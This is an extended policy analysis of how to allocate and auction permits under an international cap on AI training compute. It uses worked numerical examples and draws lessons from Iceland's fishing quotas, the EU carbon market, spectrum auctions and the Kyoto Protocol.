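Iceland is the best place to see what happens after a country gives incumbents permanent rights, because fishing matters so much to its economy. In 1984, with cod stocks in trouble, Iceland gave each fishing vessel a share of the total permitted catch of cod and other bottom-dwelling fish. The shares depended mainly on what each vessel had caught in the three years to October 1983. Owners paid nothing, and the system was supposed to be temporary. A 1990 law gave the shares no end date and let owners sell or lease them freely.

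The same law declares that the fish stocks are the common property of the Icelandic nation and that allocating quotas does not give anyone ownership or irrevocable control. But holders could sell their quotas and retire on the proceeds. The quotas came to be worth several billion dollars, in a country of fewer than 400,000 people. Much of the quota passed to buyers who had paid the full market price, which made it harder for any later government to take back. Some villages lost most of their fishing when a local holder sold.

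Most companies in the fishing industry were small, but the large ones held most of the quota. Anderson and colleagues describe the industry as dominated by small firms, reporting that 571 companies held quota at the start of the 2009–10 season and that only three had more than 5% each. The same figures imply that the 20 largest companies held at least 57% of the quota, while the 300 smallest held about 2% at most. By 2021 the ten largest alone held well over half.

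For years the public got very little of this money. In 2010, Anderson and colleagues mentioned only a special fee to cover the cost of managing the fishery. A left-wing government raised the fee sharply in 2012, and its successor cut it the following year. Since 2019, companies have paid 33% of the profit that officials estimate they make on each species.

Estimating that profit is difficult because many companies own both boats and processing plants and can set the price at which they sell fish to themselves. In July 2025, parliament kept the 33% rate but told officials to value several important species, including cod, at market prices. The government expected the change to roughly double the fee's revenue from about 10 billion krónur ($80 million) a year. The opposition debated the bill for a record length of time, until the speaker ended the debate under a rule nobody had used for decades.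 Even with the increase, companies keep two-thirds of the estimated profit.

### Haraldsson and Sveinsson v. Iceland

Erlingur Sveinn Haraldsson and Örn Snævar Sveinsson had worked as fishermen for most of their lives. They had a boat and a general fishing permit but no quota of their own. The authorities refused to give them any because others already held all of it. They had to lease quota instead, at prices that were driving them towards bankruptcy. In 2001 they told the government that they would fish without quota, landed about five tonnes of cod and reported themselves. A court fined each of them a million krónur, with three months in prison if they didn't pay, and Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

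They then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In October 2007 a majority of the committee found that Iceland had discriminated against them. The majority accepted that protecting fish stocks was a legitimate aim, that any quota system has to favour quota holders to some extent, and that past catch might have been a reasonable basis for a temporary allocation. But Iceland had made the advantage permanent, and had turned a right to use public property into something close to private property. Original holders who stopped fishing could sell or lease their quotas instead of returning them to the state for reallocation on fair terms. The majority held that Iceland had not shown this to be reasonable.

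Six members dissented. Elisabeth Palm, Ivan Shearer and Iulia Motoc thought Iceland had carefully balanced the general interest against the interests of individual fishermen, and that existing operators needed stability because they had invested so much. Yuji Iwasawa argued that states should have wide discretion over economic regulation. This is a fair concern, since governments favour existing users in many trades and a human rights committee can't redesign every licensing system. But the majority's objection was fairly narrow and would not have applied to free quotas that expired.

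The committee asked Iceland to compensate the two men and review the system. The Human Rights Committee's *Follow-up Jurisprudence* (2008) records Iceland's reply of June 2008. The government asked whether minor changes would be enough and said it could not dismantle the system in six months. It refused to pay the men because it feared that everyone else without quota would claim too. It also thought the state might be unable to recover the quotas without compensating the holders, even though the law said the holders did not own them. Within the committee, Shearer, by then in charge of following up the case, said it had called for radical changes, while Michael O'Flaherty said it had asked only for a review.

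The two men gained very little from winning. Iceland's Supreme Court had already refused to reopen their case. In early 2009, after the country's banks and then its government had collapsed, a new fisheries minister promised to honour the earlier commitments but asked for more time. Later that year, Iceland gave newcomers a way in by opening a summer coastal fishery to small boats without quota, but it left the main quota system in place.

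### From fish to chips

Iceland's most useful lesson for a compute treaty is that a government can write public ownership into the first line of a law and still lose most of the income if holders may keep and sell their rights indefinitely. The temporary allocation became hard to undo as people bought quotas, borrowed against them and planned around them. AI firms would do the same with free permits. A start-up that had to lease permits from Google would be in much the same position as Haraldsson and Sveinsson, except that it would also be paying a direct competitor.

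The committee's decision itself would give the start-up little legal help. Only individuals can bring complaints, the committee cannot enforce its decisions, and neither the United States nor China has accepted the complaints procedure. The majority's reasoning also relied on an Icelandic law that described the fish as common property, so it would carry more weight with negotiators if the treaty described permits in a similar way.

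The case for leaving rents with users is stronger in fishing than in compute. If boats catch less this year, there can be more fish next year, and a permanent share of the catch gives its owner a stake in that growth. Leaving chips idle produces no comparable growth. A regulator might allow more training once it became safer, but that could make permits worth less. In the invented market, raising the cap from 60 units to 70 would cut the price of a permit from $100 million to $75 million and the total rent from $6 billion to $5.25 billion. A firm that planned to sell its permits would therefore have reason to oppose a higher cap, even if better safety methods had made it harmless.

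Chips also don't last as long as most fishing boats, let alone fishing villages. If they last about four years, a firm's investment in the chips it owned when the cap began can't justify decades of free permits, because the firm would replace those chips several times over that period, each time knowing about the cap. Some losses, such as those on buildings and power supplies, would last longer. If a treaty did give firms free permits for their chips, it could count only chips they owned before negotiations began and cut the allocation each year by a quarter of its initial size, so that it ended at about the time the chips wore out.

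## Choosing between auctions and free permits

Whatever negotiators decide about who deserves the rent, a regulator will need a way to distribute the permits. It can sell them, give them away based on past use or on output, or start with free permits and shift to sales. All four methods can issue the same 60 permits, but they differ in who becomes richer on the first day and in what firms then do to get more permits.

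### Four ways to hand out 60 permits

Suppose that before the cap, an older developer used 70 of the 100 units in the invented market and a newer one used the other 30.

In an auction, each bidder states how many permits it would buy at each price, and the seller finds the price at which bidders together want exactly 60 permits. If they compete, that price is $100 million, and a public seller initially collects the full $6 billion. An auction rewards firms for having valuable projects and using less compute, but not for having been large in the past.

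Under grandfathering, the regulator gives each firm free permits equal to the same fraction of its past compute use. Here the fraction is 0.6, so the older firm gets 42 permits and the newer one 18. If the regulator permanently fixes the base years used to measure past use, nothing a firm does later changes its share. If it keeps moving the base years forward, a firm that cuts back now gets fewer permits later, so the rule rewards heavy use of the compute that the treaty limits.

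A benchmark gives each firm permits at a standard rate per unit of output. For steel, the regulator would multiply tonnes of steel by the carbon dioxide that an efficient plant emits per tonne. Suppose regulators had a similar unit for AI, and the older firm produced 70 units while the newer, more efficient firm produced 50. At half a permit per unit, the firms would receive 35 and 25 permits. The rule rewards a firm for using less compute per unit, but also for producing more.

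Under a mixed system, the regulator sells some permits and gives away the rest, usually raising the share sold over time. The free share could be as small as the hold-harmless share. Firms would have a reason to oppose each increase in the share sold.

| Who holds the $6bn on the first day | Public seller | Older firm | Newer firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $6bn | none | none |
| Free, by past use | none | $4.2bn | $1.8bn |
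| Free, by output benchmark | none | $3.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Half sold, half free by past use | $3bn | $2.1bn | $0.9bn |

The benchmark row is the least realistic because AI has no standard unit of output like a tonne of steel. A regulator could count words generated or customers served, but each measure would favour different firms. Training is even harder to benchmark because its output is a more capable model, and it would be perverse for a safety treaty to give extra permits for more capable models.

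### Why free permits don't make compute cheaper

A firm that gets free permits won't necessarily pass the saving on. Suppose a regulator gives a developer 10 permits worth $100 million each, making it $1 billion richer, and the developer rents out compute to other firms that want to train. Providing a unit of compute costs the developer $80 million and the permit cost it nothing, but it can still charge its customers for the permit's market value.

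A customer now offers $150 million for a unit with its permit. Accepting would leave the developer $70 million after costs, but it could sell the permit alone for $100 million. It will therefore refuse anything below $180 million, which is what a developer that had bought its permits would also charge. The developer would also reject a training run of its own worth $150 million a unit, because it would earn more by selling the permit. Using a free permit means giving up the money from selling it, which economists call an opportunity cost.

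Governments could order the developer to charge only $80 million. Buyers would then want 110 units, but only 60 would be available, so the customers served first would receive the rent instead.

People who use AI pay for answers from a finished model, and a cap on training doesn't limit how many answers that model can give. Once a model exists, its developer sets prices by what rivals charge and what the model costs to run, whether it paid $1 billion for permits or got them free. The cost of a permit matters earlier, when the developer decides whether to train the model, but a free permit affects that decision just as much, because using it means giving up the money from selling it.

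### When the method changes who trains

The argument can be put in symbols. Let V(q) be what a developer's projects are worth if it uses q units of compute, s the price of compute, p the price of a permit and A the number of permits it receives free:

Profit = V(q) − sq − p(q − A)

The developer gains by adding compute until V′(q), the value of one more unit, falls to s + p. A doesn't appear in that condition, so a developer with 40 free permits and an otherwise identical one with none will use the same amount of compute. The economists Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property. Under certain conditions, the initial allocation affects neither who uses the permits nor the total cost of meeting the cap. When those conditions hold, governments can choose the allocation on grounds of fairness or politics without making the cap work any worse.

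The property fails when a firm can get more free permits by changing its behavior. If a firm receives a fraction a of a free permit for each unit of compute it uses, it will expand until V′(q) = s + p(1 − a), as if the permit price were p(1 − a) rather than p.

Suppose commercial developers and university laboratories each account for half of demand in the invented market. With an ordinary auction, each group uses 30 units. If the regulator instead gives commercial developers half a permit for every unit they use and sells the rest to any buyer, the permit price rises to about $133 million. Including permits, a unit then effectively costs commercial developers $147 million and laboratories $213 million, so developers use 38 units and laboratories use 22. The cap still holds, but some commercial projects worth less than $150 million a unit displace laboratory projects worth over $200 million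 a unit.

Hahn and Stavins list other conditions that can fail. Trading may be expensive, one firm may be big enough to move the permit price, or managers may use the permits they have without considering what they could sell them for. Their review of past pollution markets found support for the property in some but not in others. The property seems less likely to hold in a compute market with a handful of very large traders. Even so, if a treaty gives away any permits, the trouble with basing them on future use is another reason to count only use from before negotiations began.

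### Europe's power stations

The European Union's carbon market is the best test of free permits, because it is large and has used several allocation methods. In its first three years, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued more than 2.2 billion permits a year, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and gave nearly all of them away. About 60% went to the power sector. A main purpose of the free permits was to win big polluters' support by protecting their profits.

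Power companies then raised their prices. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, explain why economists expected this. At a permit price of €20, a coal plant uses up €17 of permits for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a gas plant €9.60. The most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price that all plants receive. If that is a coal plant, the price can rise by up to €17 per megawatt-hour, whether companies bought their permits or received them for free.

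Their first test used contracts traded in 2005 for electricity to be delivered in 2006. They subtracted the cost of fuel from the price of power and measured how closely the remainder followed the cost of carbon permits. A pass-through of 100% means power prices rose by the full cost of the permits. They found a pass-through of 117% for peak hours and 60% for off-peak hours in Germany, and 78% and 80% in the Netherlands.

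The second test compared the electricity price in each hour on the German exchange from January 2005 to March 2006 with the price in the same hour in 2004, before the carbon market opened. Sijm and colleagues concluded that generators had passed on the full value of their permits to customers. In September 2005, when Germans were arguing about whether companies should charge customers for permits they had received for free, the generators became more cautious about doing so for a while, then resumed.

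These estimates are rough. A pass-through of 117% suggests something else also pushed up German prices, and Sijm and colleagues suspect the rising cost of gas. Their Dutch peak figure was only 38% when they used the first seven months of the year. But the two methods broadly agree with each other and with the theory, so it seems safe to conclude that generators charged customers for most of the value of permits they had received free.

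They also estimated the profits, using a model of the power markets in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands. With permits at €20 each and companies getting 90% of the permits they needed for free, the free permits were worth between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion a year. These are windfall profits, which firms would not have made without the cap and its free permits.

In the model's competitive scenarios, power companies as a group still gained €1.7 billion to €5.9 billion when they had to buy all their permits, because nuclear plants sold electricity at the higher price and needed no permits. Firms that burned a lot of coal lost money under an auction but gained when permits were free. Under a cap on training, the owner of a good AI model trained before the cap began would be in a similar position to the owner of a nuclear plant. The owner could profit from weaker competition without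 buying permits, so a public body that auctioned permits would collect the scarcity rent on new training but not this gain.

### Steel, cement and foreign competition

Since 2013, European power stations have had to buy their permits, with exceptions in some of the poorer member states. Heavy industry kept getting them free, because governments feared that steel and cement production would move to countries without a carbon price (known as carbon leakage).

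The number of free permits for a factory came from a formula:

Free permits = benchmark × past output × leakage factor × correction factor

The benchmark was the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of European plants in 2007–08. Firms could base their past output on 2005–07 or 2009–10, and most chose the earlier period, before the financial crisis cut production. The leakage factor was 1 for the industries most exposed to foreign competition, and the correction factor fell from about 94% in 2013 to 82% in 2020. Although this system used a benchmark, its effects were closer to those of grandfathering, because a factory that made an extra tonne of steel in 2016 got no extra permits for it. The independence argument therefore suggests that the tonne's price should have reflected the full cost of carbon.

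*Additional profits of sectors and firms from the EU ETS 2008-2019* (De Bruyn, Juijn and Schep, 2021) estimates how much industry profited from the scheme. All three authors work for the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned the report. It covers the 15 industrial sectors with the highest emissions in 19 countries and gives all figures in 2019 euros.

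| Source of extra profit, 2008–2019 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| More free permits than emissions | €1.6bn |
| Cheap foreign credits used in place of permits | €3bn |
| Charging customers for free permits | €26–46bn |
| Total | €30bn to over €50bn |

The first line comes from subtracting each plant's recorded emissions from its permits and valuing the difference at that year's average price. Industry built up a large surplus before 2013 and has been short of permits since. Over the whole period, 63% of plants got at least as many free permits as they needed. Cement makers did best on this measure, with permits for 1,561 million tonnes against emissions of 1,310 million.

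The third line makes up most of the total and is much less certain. De Bruyn and colleagues could not observe what a tonne of steel would have cost without the carbon market, so they took cautious rates from earlier statistical studies of how prices followed carbon costs. They argue that companies could have charged customers for free permits without managers intending to. An inefficient plant that has to buy some of its permits needs a higher price to cover the cost, and if that plant sets the market price, all its competitors receive the higher price too.

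The steel industry rejects this. Its trade association, EUROFER (2016), disputed an earlier CE Delft study that had put steelmakers' windfall at about €9 billion. It argued that European steelmakers could not raise their prices without losing customers to imports, while prices were collapsing and plants were closing. It objected that the study's pass-through rate came from comparing European carbon prices with the production costs of a single Japanese plant in a different year. It attributed the surplus permits to a crisis in which demand had fallen by a quarter. It added that the study had left out the higher electricity prices steelmakers were paying because power companies passed on their own carbon costs.

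Some of these points are good. De Bruyn and colleagues responded to the criticism about imports by subtracting an estimate of the profits firms lost along with market share, and the gains still outweighed the losses in every sector. They did not subtract the extra cost of electricity or firms' spending on cutting emissions, so the 2021 figure for steel, €12 billion to €16 billion, is probably too high as an estimate of steelmakers' net gain. But the falling prices EUROFER describes don't rule out a windfall, since prices might have fallen further without the carbon cost. NERA Economic Consulting, which EUROFER hired to review the evidence, accepted that the public has a legitimate interest in limiting windfall profits.

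The case for free permits in AI also depends on foreign competition. A global cap would bind every developer's foreign rivals, so nobody could undercut the permit holders from abroad. AI developers would then resemble Europe's power companies more than its steelmakers. EUROFER itself said that power companies could pass on their carbon costs because they faced no international competition. The best argument for free permits would disappear, while the windfall from them would be close to its maximum. If important countries stayed outside the treaty, the argument would return, but the treaty would have the more serious problem of not limiting those countries' compute.

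### What Europe still gives away

The EU's shift to auctions is far from complete. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), the system has raised more than €270 billion since 2013, mostly for member states, and has given away permits worth about €255 billion. EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions* reports that free permits should cover roughly 75% of industrial companies' emissions under new benchmarks for 2026–2030.

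Europe's plan for ending free permits depends on a border levy. Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* describes the levy as a tax on certain imports based on the carbon dioxide released in making them. It began to take effect at the start of 2026, and the industries it protects are supposed to lose their free permits as it grows. But in July 2026 the Commission proposed slowing this phase-out and completing it in 2038. Other industries would keep free permits after 2030 if they invested an amount equal to the permits' full value in cutting emissions within the EU. A firm that moved production abroad would have to return permits, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments with carbon markets.

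As a compromise, an investment condition lets a firm keep its free permits but limits how it can spend the money. The firm could still receive a windfall if it had already planned the same investment.

Industry has meanwhile been winning more free permits. In October, the European Parliament voted 474 to 82 to increase them for 2026–2030 (Votemap, *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*). In November, negotiators provisionally agreed on about 121 million free permits for energy-intensive industries (The Brussels Times, *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*, 2026).

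The argument about windfalls continues. Sandbag (2026), a climate think tank, says that steelmakers will receive generous free permits until 2030 while the border levy lets them charge customers for carbon. Thyssenkrupp, the German steelmaker, replied that the real difficulty starts in 2030, when free permits fall. Eggert (2026), speaking for EUROFER in *ETS review*, called it "a fantasy" to expect the whole industry to be clean by 2033 without affordable electricity and hydrogen. The two sides are partly talking about different years, and a firm can make a windfall now and a loss later. But with each year of free permits, firms make more plans that depend on them. A compute treaty that started with a mix of auctions and free permits would do well to fix the final date of free permits in its text, with no review before then.

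### Free permits for running AI

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, proposes a system for AI close to the one Europe uses for industry. A governing body would give every company above a certain size free "AI Allowances", each covering an amount of electrical power for running finished models. Companies could trade or save their allowances, and would face heavy penalties for exceeding them. Training would stay unlimited because Bornstein and Bedi think capping it would be unrealistic and harm research. They aim to cut pollution and help universities and small firms compete.

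A company's allowances would equal the number of computing operations it performs, times a benchmark for the power each operation should need, times an adjustment that regulators could use to reward clean energy or penalise bad conduct. A company that uses 20% less power per operation than the benchmark would have a fifth of its allowances left over to sell.

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less. In their model, x is the number of operations, and using more improves a model's performance at a diminishing rate set by k. Each operation costs a to run, and b is the price of permission for one more. Without the scheme, a company chooses

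x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

and with it

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and both costs are 0.01, for example, use falls from 10 to about 7.1. The number of free allowances appears nowhere in the second formula, so this is the independence property again.

However, the proof treats a company's allowances as fixed, whereas the scheme ties them to output. A company that computes more this year could expect more allowances later. If an extra operation earned future allowances worth 90% of b, the effective charge would be only a tenth of b, and use would fall from 10 to about 9.5. The proof also takes the price b as given. If most companies beat the benchmark, there would be many sellers and few buyers, and the price could drop to almost nothing. Regulators could respond by tightening the benchmark every year, but a scheme whose supply of permits grows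 with use is better described as a reward for efficiency than as a cap.

The gains might also go to the wrong firms. Bornstein and Bedi hope that efficient start-ups will earn money by selling spare allowances to large, wasteful companies, but under a benchmark the largest company in the market could easily be the one that profits. They report that Google has cut its emissions per query more than thirtyfold, and few start-ups can design their own chips and data centres.

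Bornstein and Bedi make the permits free for the same reason Europe gave away carbon permits. If companies had to pay, some would move abroad, which the paper calls "AI leakage". The worry is reasonable for a national scheme, but under a worldwide one there would be nowhere to move to. Because each answer uses up some allowance, companies running AI would also have every reason to charge customers for permits they got free, just as electricity generators do.

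### Auctioned permits weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal is the opposite in most respects. It caps training instead of use, and a regulator auctions the permits. The revenue could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating cost more than complying.

Its most original feature is weighting by risk. Independent evaluators would score a developer's safeguards, and the score would set a multiplier on the number of permits the developer needs. Suppose a developer uses 10 units of compute and starts with a multiplier of 1. If better security lowers the multiplier to 0.9, the developer needs nine permits instead of 10 and saves $100 million a year. The ordinary permit price gives developers no such reason to be careful, because it is the same for reckless and safe runs.

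That $100 million saving also makes the scheme vulnerable, because it gives developers a reason to choose lenient evaluators or train models to do well on the tests. Christoph compares the weights to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, and acknowledges that those rules have the same gaming problem. Nobody has a record of AI disasters comparable to bank regulators' long records of which loans went bad.

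The weights also loosen the cap. If every developer in the invented market earned a multiplier of 0.75, 60 permits would cover 80 units of compute. A unit would then cost users $140 million, each permit would sell for about $67 million, and the rent would fall from $6 billion to $4 billion. More training might be fine if the developers really had become safer. A regulator that wanted to keep total compute at 60 units would have to issue fewer permits as scores improved, which would reduce the reward for improving them.

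Christoph lists other difficulties, including developers who split a big run into small pieces to avoid the rules, and monitoring that governments might use to spy on companies. The proposal is a short article and leaves out the auction rules, which matter a good deal when so few firms could afford to bid.

### Collusion

Auctions work well when many bidders compete, but a compute auction might have only five or six serious bidders, several with business ties to each other.

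Governments usually sell pollution permits in sealed-bid auctions with a uniform price, where every winner pays the same amount per permit. Europe sells carbon permits this way. One version, which sets the price at the highest losing bid, is easy for small firms to use because they can bid what a permit is worth to them without fear of paying more than other winners. If winners paid their own bids instead, everyone would try to guess the lowest winning bid, and large firms with better information would guess best.

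Uniform pricing gives large bidders a reason to bid for fewer permits than they want. Suppose a developer could buy 19 permits at $95 million each, but bidding for a twentieth would push the price of every permit to $100 million. The twentieth would cost it $100 million plus $5 million more on each of the other 19, or $195 million. It will probably stop at 19 even if the twentieth would be worth $150 million to it. The public then collects less, and the permit goes to a less valuable project.

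Two bidders can also use the format to share the market. If each bids $200 million for 30 permits and only $1 million for any more, together they win all 60 at the highest losing bid of $1 million, and the public receives $60 million instead of $6 billion. Neither has a reason to break the arrangement, because to win a thirty-first permit it would have to outbid the other's $200 million and then pay that price on every permit.

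Firms have used bids in an open auction to signal how to divide what is on sale. In 1999 Germany sold ten blocks of radio spectrum in an open auction where each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives 20, and T-Mobil understood the bids as an offer to split the blocks at that price. It bid 20 million on the first five, and the auction ended with the blocks split evenly. Sealed bids would have prevented that signal, though not an agreement reached beforehand.

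A reserve price, below which the seller keeps the permits, limits the loss of revenue. With a reserve of $80 million, the two colluding bidders would have to pay at least $4.8 billion. Switzerland set its reserve too low when it auctioned four mobile-phone licences in 2000. Shortly before the auction, the number of bidders fell from nine to four, and each got one licence for about the minimum price.

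The reserve is hard to set because estimates of the rent from compute vary widely. At a reserve of $120 million, developers in the invented market would buy only 52 permits, making the cap effectively tighter than the treaty's. Revenue would rise slightly, to $6.24 billion, so a seller that cared mostly about money would be tempted to set the reserve too high.

### Hoarding and concentration

A developer can profit from buying permits just to keep them from rivals. Suppose the leading developer makes $3 billion a year while it alone has the best model, and a challenger needs 10 permits to catch up. If the challenger catches up, competition will leave each of them with $1 billion, before the cost of permits. The challenger can therefore pay at most $1 billion for the 10 permits, while the leader would pay up to $2 billion to keep it out. The leader wins the auction for just over $1 billion,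 leaves the permits unused and is still about $1 billion better off than if it had let the challenger in.

In this case, the highest bidder is the company with the most to lose from competition, and its bid doesn't reflect how useful its training would be. Auctions don't create this problem, since the leader could also buy up permits from companies that got them free. But if the regulator gave out free permits based on past use, the leader would start with more of them than its rivals. OpenAI, for example, would begin with about two and a half times as many permits as xAI if their shares matched the compute they had at the end of 2025.

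Regulators could make permits expire at the end of the year and put unused ones into the next auction. That would make hoarding an annual expense, although the sums above suggest that some firms would pay it. A stricter rule that punished firms for leaving permits unused would encourage pointless training runs, which would work against the treaty's safety purpose.

A holding limit addresses the problem more directly. The carbon market for power stations in the north-eastern United States lets no bidder buy more than 25% of the permits in one auction. With 60 compute permits, the same limit would be 15 per developer, so at least four developers would have to share them. Regulators would need to count subsidiaries and close partners as a single firm. In AI, they would face many disputes over who counts as a partner, because cloud companies own large stakes in the developers they supply.

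The limit has a cost even if nobody evades it. If one developer had 20 units' worth of projects that were each worth $200 million, a limit of 15 would send five permits to projects worth about $180 million, and society would lose roughly $100 million a year. It would also stop any developer from putting more than 15 units into a single run. People who worry most about giant training runs might see that as an advantage, but they might be less happy about the effect on racing. Four developers of similar size have more reason to hurry than one with a comfortable lead, and inspectors would have four to watch. On the other hand, a single permitted developer would have enormous power. A limit of about a quarter seems a reasonable compromise, but the designers of carbon markets with such limits never had to consider whether competition between polluters might be dangerous.

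## Deciding which body sells the permits and keeps the money

Whoever auctions the permits keeps the money unless the treaty provides otherwise. An international body could sell all the permits and hold the revenue. Alternatively, each government could receive a quota of permits and sell them or give them to its firms. A compromise would let governments sell their permits but require them to pass on an agreed share of the revenue.

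### Three ways to issue 60 permits

Suppose the treaty caps training at 60 units and quotas would give the United States 50% of the permits, China 30% and all other countries 20%. These shares, like the rest of the example, are made up. At $100 million per permit, America's 30 permits would bring in $3.0 billion a year and China's 18 would bring in $1.8 billion.

| Who holds the $6bn at first | International seller | National quotas | National quotas, 20% passed on |
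|---|---|---|---|
| United States | none | $3.0bn | $2.4bn |
| China | none | $1.8bn | $1.44bn |
| Other countries | none | $1.2bn | $0.96bn |
| Common fund | $6.0bn | none | $1.2bn |

An international seller would then have to choose how to divide the $6 billion. If it divided the money by population, the United States would get about $0.25 billion, a twelfth of what its quota would bring in. China would get about $1 billion and India slightly more.

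Under national quotas, the $100 million price assumes that developers can buy any country's permits, but the US government might bar Chinese developers from buying American ones. Suppose American developers account for 60% of demand, Chinese developers for 24% and others for 16%, and permits can't cross borders. American permits would then sell for $120 million and all the others for $70 million. American revenue would rise to $3.6 billion and Chinese revenue would fall to $1.26 billion. The worldwide total would fall to $5.7 billion, because some American projects would go without permits while less valuable projects elsewhere got them.

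Governments would also be tempted to sell too many permits. A 61st permit would lower the price of every permit by $2.5 million, so an international seller would lose $52.5 million by issuing it. If China issued it, China would gain $52.5 million and the other governments would lose a total of $105 million. A government with a quota of only one permit would gain $95 million by secretly selling a second. Inspectors would therefore have to count permits as well as chips. An international seller would also earn more by overselling if the cap were below about 50 units.

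Finally, if each government can choose whether to sell its permits or give them away, developers that have to buy them will point to rival countries where they are free. Free permits wouldn't make an extra unit of training cheaper, but they would make foreign competitors richer, and that may persuade a finance ministry to give up its $3 billion. A treaty could prevent this by requiring every government to auction its permits.

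### What governments can claim

Governments would do most of the enforcement of a cap, and they could reasonably deduct the cost from the revenue first. That cost is probably small. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year. If policing compute cost about as much, it would take less than 1% of the $60 billion middle guess for a real rent.

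Governments can also claim the permit revenue because the chips are on their territory. But data centres already pay local taxes and buy their land and power, and the $80 million supply price includes those payments. Dividing quotas by where the chips were when negotiations began would be grandfathering for countries, and would give them the same incentive to build more beforehand.

It is also unclear which country a chip belongs to. Suppose an American cloud company runs five units of compute in Malaysia. If quotas are 60% of past use, the quota for those chips is three permits, worth $300 million a year. Malaysia would get the permits if the rule assigned chips by location, and the United States would get them if it went by ownership.

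The third basis for the governments' claim is that they can refuse to join. Like firms' threats to block a cap, this gives them bargaining power rather than a right to the money, and some countries have much more bargaining power than others.

Countries with little compute can still make the argument from exclusion. Other countries can't rebut it by saying that they enforce the cap or host the compute, because a country such as Kenya would be forbidden to host it. Most countries with little compute have little bargaining power, but those that make the chips or chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, could ask for far more than their own use of compute would justify.

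Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blogger's summary of the AI Futures Project's scenario, describes an agreement made between the United States and China. The rest of the world joins later with almost no vote, in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. The summary describes the chipmaking countries as client states on short leashes and the offer to everyone else as a nice gesture that the plan doesn't strictly need. That may be realistic about power, but a government that gives up a right to train would be unwise to accept a gesture when it could ask for a percentage in the treaty.

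### The price of American and Chinese consent

The two largest holders of compute can limit that percentage, because a cap without either of them would achieve little. In the invented market, the cap costs developers and suppliers $8 billion a year before anyone receives permit revenue. If countries bear these losses in proportion to their quotas, the United States loses $4.0 billion and recovers only $3.0 billion, even if it keeps all the revenue from its permits. It gains from the treaty only if it values the added safety at more than $1 billion a year. China loses $2.4 billion and recovers $1.8 billion, so it must value the added safety at more than $0.6 billion a year to gain.

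Let S be what a government thinks the added safety is worth, L its country's losses, R its permit revenue and t the share it must pass on. It gains by signing if S + (1 − t)R is greater than L, which means that

t < 1 − (L − S)/R

If the United States values the cap's safety benefit at $2.5 billion and China values it at $1.05 billion, the United States would pay up to 50% of its permit revenue into the common fund and China would pay up to 25%. A treaty with a single rate could therefore take no more than 25%, which would give the fund $1.5 billion. Charging each country the most it would accept would raise more, but the United States would want to know why it was paying twice China's rate.

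This assumes that a refusal ends the treaty. A smaller country might expect the others to keep the cap without it. It would then get most of the safety benefit even if it stayed out, so it would want a larger payment to join.

The formula also becomes much less useful if governments take the danger seriously. A government that thought the cap would prevent a catastrophe would value it at far more than a few billion dollars and should sign even if it had to give up all the revenue. But America and China would each know this about the other, and each could hold out for better terms. This seems the more likely situation if a cap is ever agreed, since governments that valued the safety at only a billion or two would be unlikely to negotiate one. The share that reached other countries would then depend more on how hard America and China bargained than on what they could afford.

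### Kyoto's spare permits

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows how national quotas can go wrong. It gave each industrialised country a number of permits for 2008–2012, each for a tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and let governments sell them to one another. Most countries got somewhat fewer permits than they would have needed to cover their 1990 emissions. Russia and Ukraine got enough to cover all of theirs, even though the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut Russia's emissions by about a third and Ukraine's by about half. Russia ended the period with nearly 6 billion unused permits and Ukraine with about 2.5 billion. Critics called these surpluses "hot air" because neither country had needed a climate policy to get them.

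Russia had a strong bargaining position over the Kyoto Protocol, which could take effect only once countries with 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. When the United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001, Russia's 17% became indispensable. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

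America's departure also removed the biggest expected buyer, so most of the surplus went unsold. Some of the sales were embarrassing. Slovakia sold 15 million permits for about €5 each to an obscure company whose address was a garage in Washington state, and the company resold them at a profit. Ukraine sold about €320 million worth to Japan to fund environmental projects, and the next Ukrainian government accused its predecessor of spending the money on pensions, which the predecessor denied.

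Russia and Ukraine also sold credits for individual projects that were supposed to cut emissions, and they supplied most of the credits in this scheme. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute later judged that about three-quarters of the scheme's credits probably didn't represent real cuts, and estimated that it might have increased emissions by 600 million tonnes.

Kyoto's total was so loose partly because it was the sum of what each government had negotiated for itself. Compute negotiators could avoid this by fixing the total at 60 permits first and dividing them afterwards. A country that negotiated five permits for data centres it never built would still collect $500 million a year. But those permits would come out of other countries' quotas, so their governments would have a reason to object, and the cap would stay at 60.

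### How Europe divides its auction money

Until 2012, each member government in the European Union's carbon market drew up a plan for how many permits to issue, subject to the European Commission's approval. Most were generous to their own industries. In the first trading period, permits exceeded emissions, and the price fell from about €30 in April 2006 to a few cents by the end of 2007.

Europe has had a single emissions cap since 2013. Most governments sell their permits through one exchange in Leipzig, but the money goes to national treasuries, so selling permits jointly doesn't require pooling the revenue. Governments currently receive 90% of the permits for auction in proportion to their past emissions. The other 10% goes to poorer members to promote solidarity and growth. Before this division, some permits go to separate funds for innovation and for modernising energy systems.

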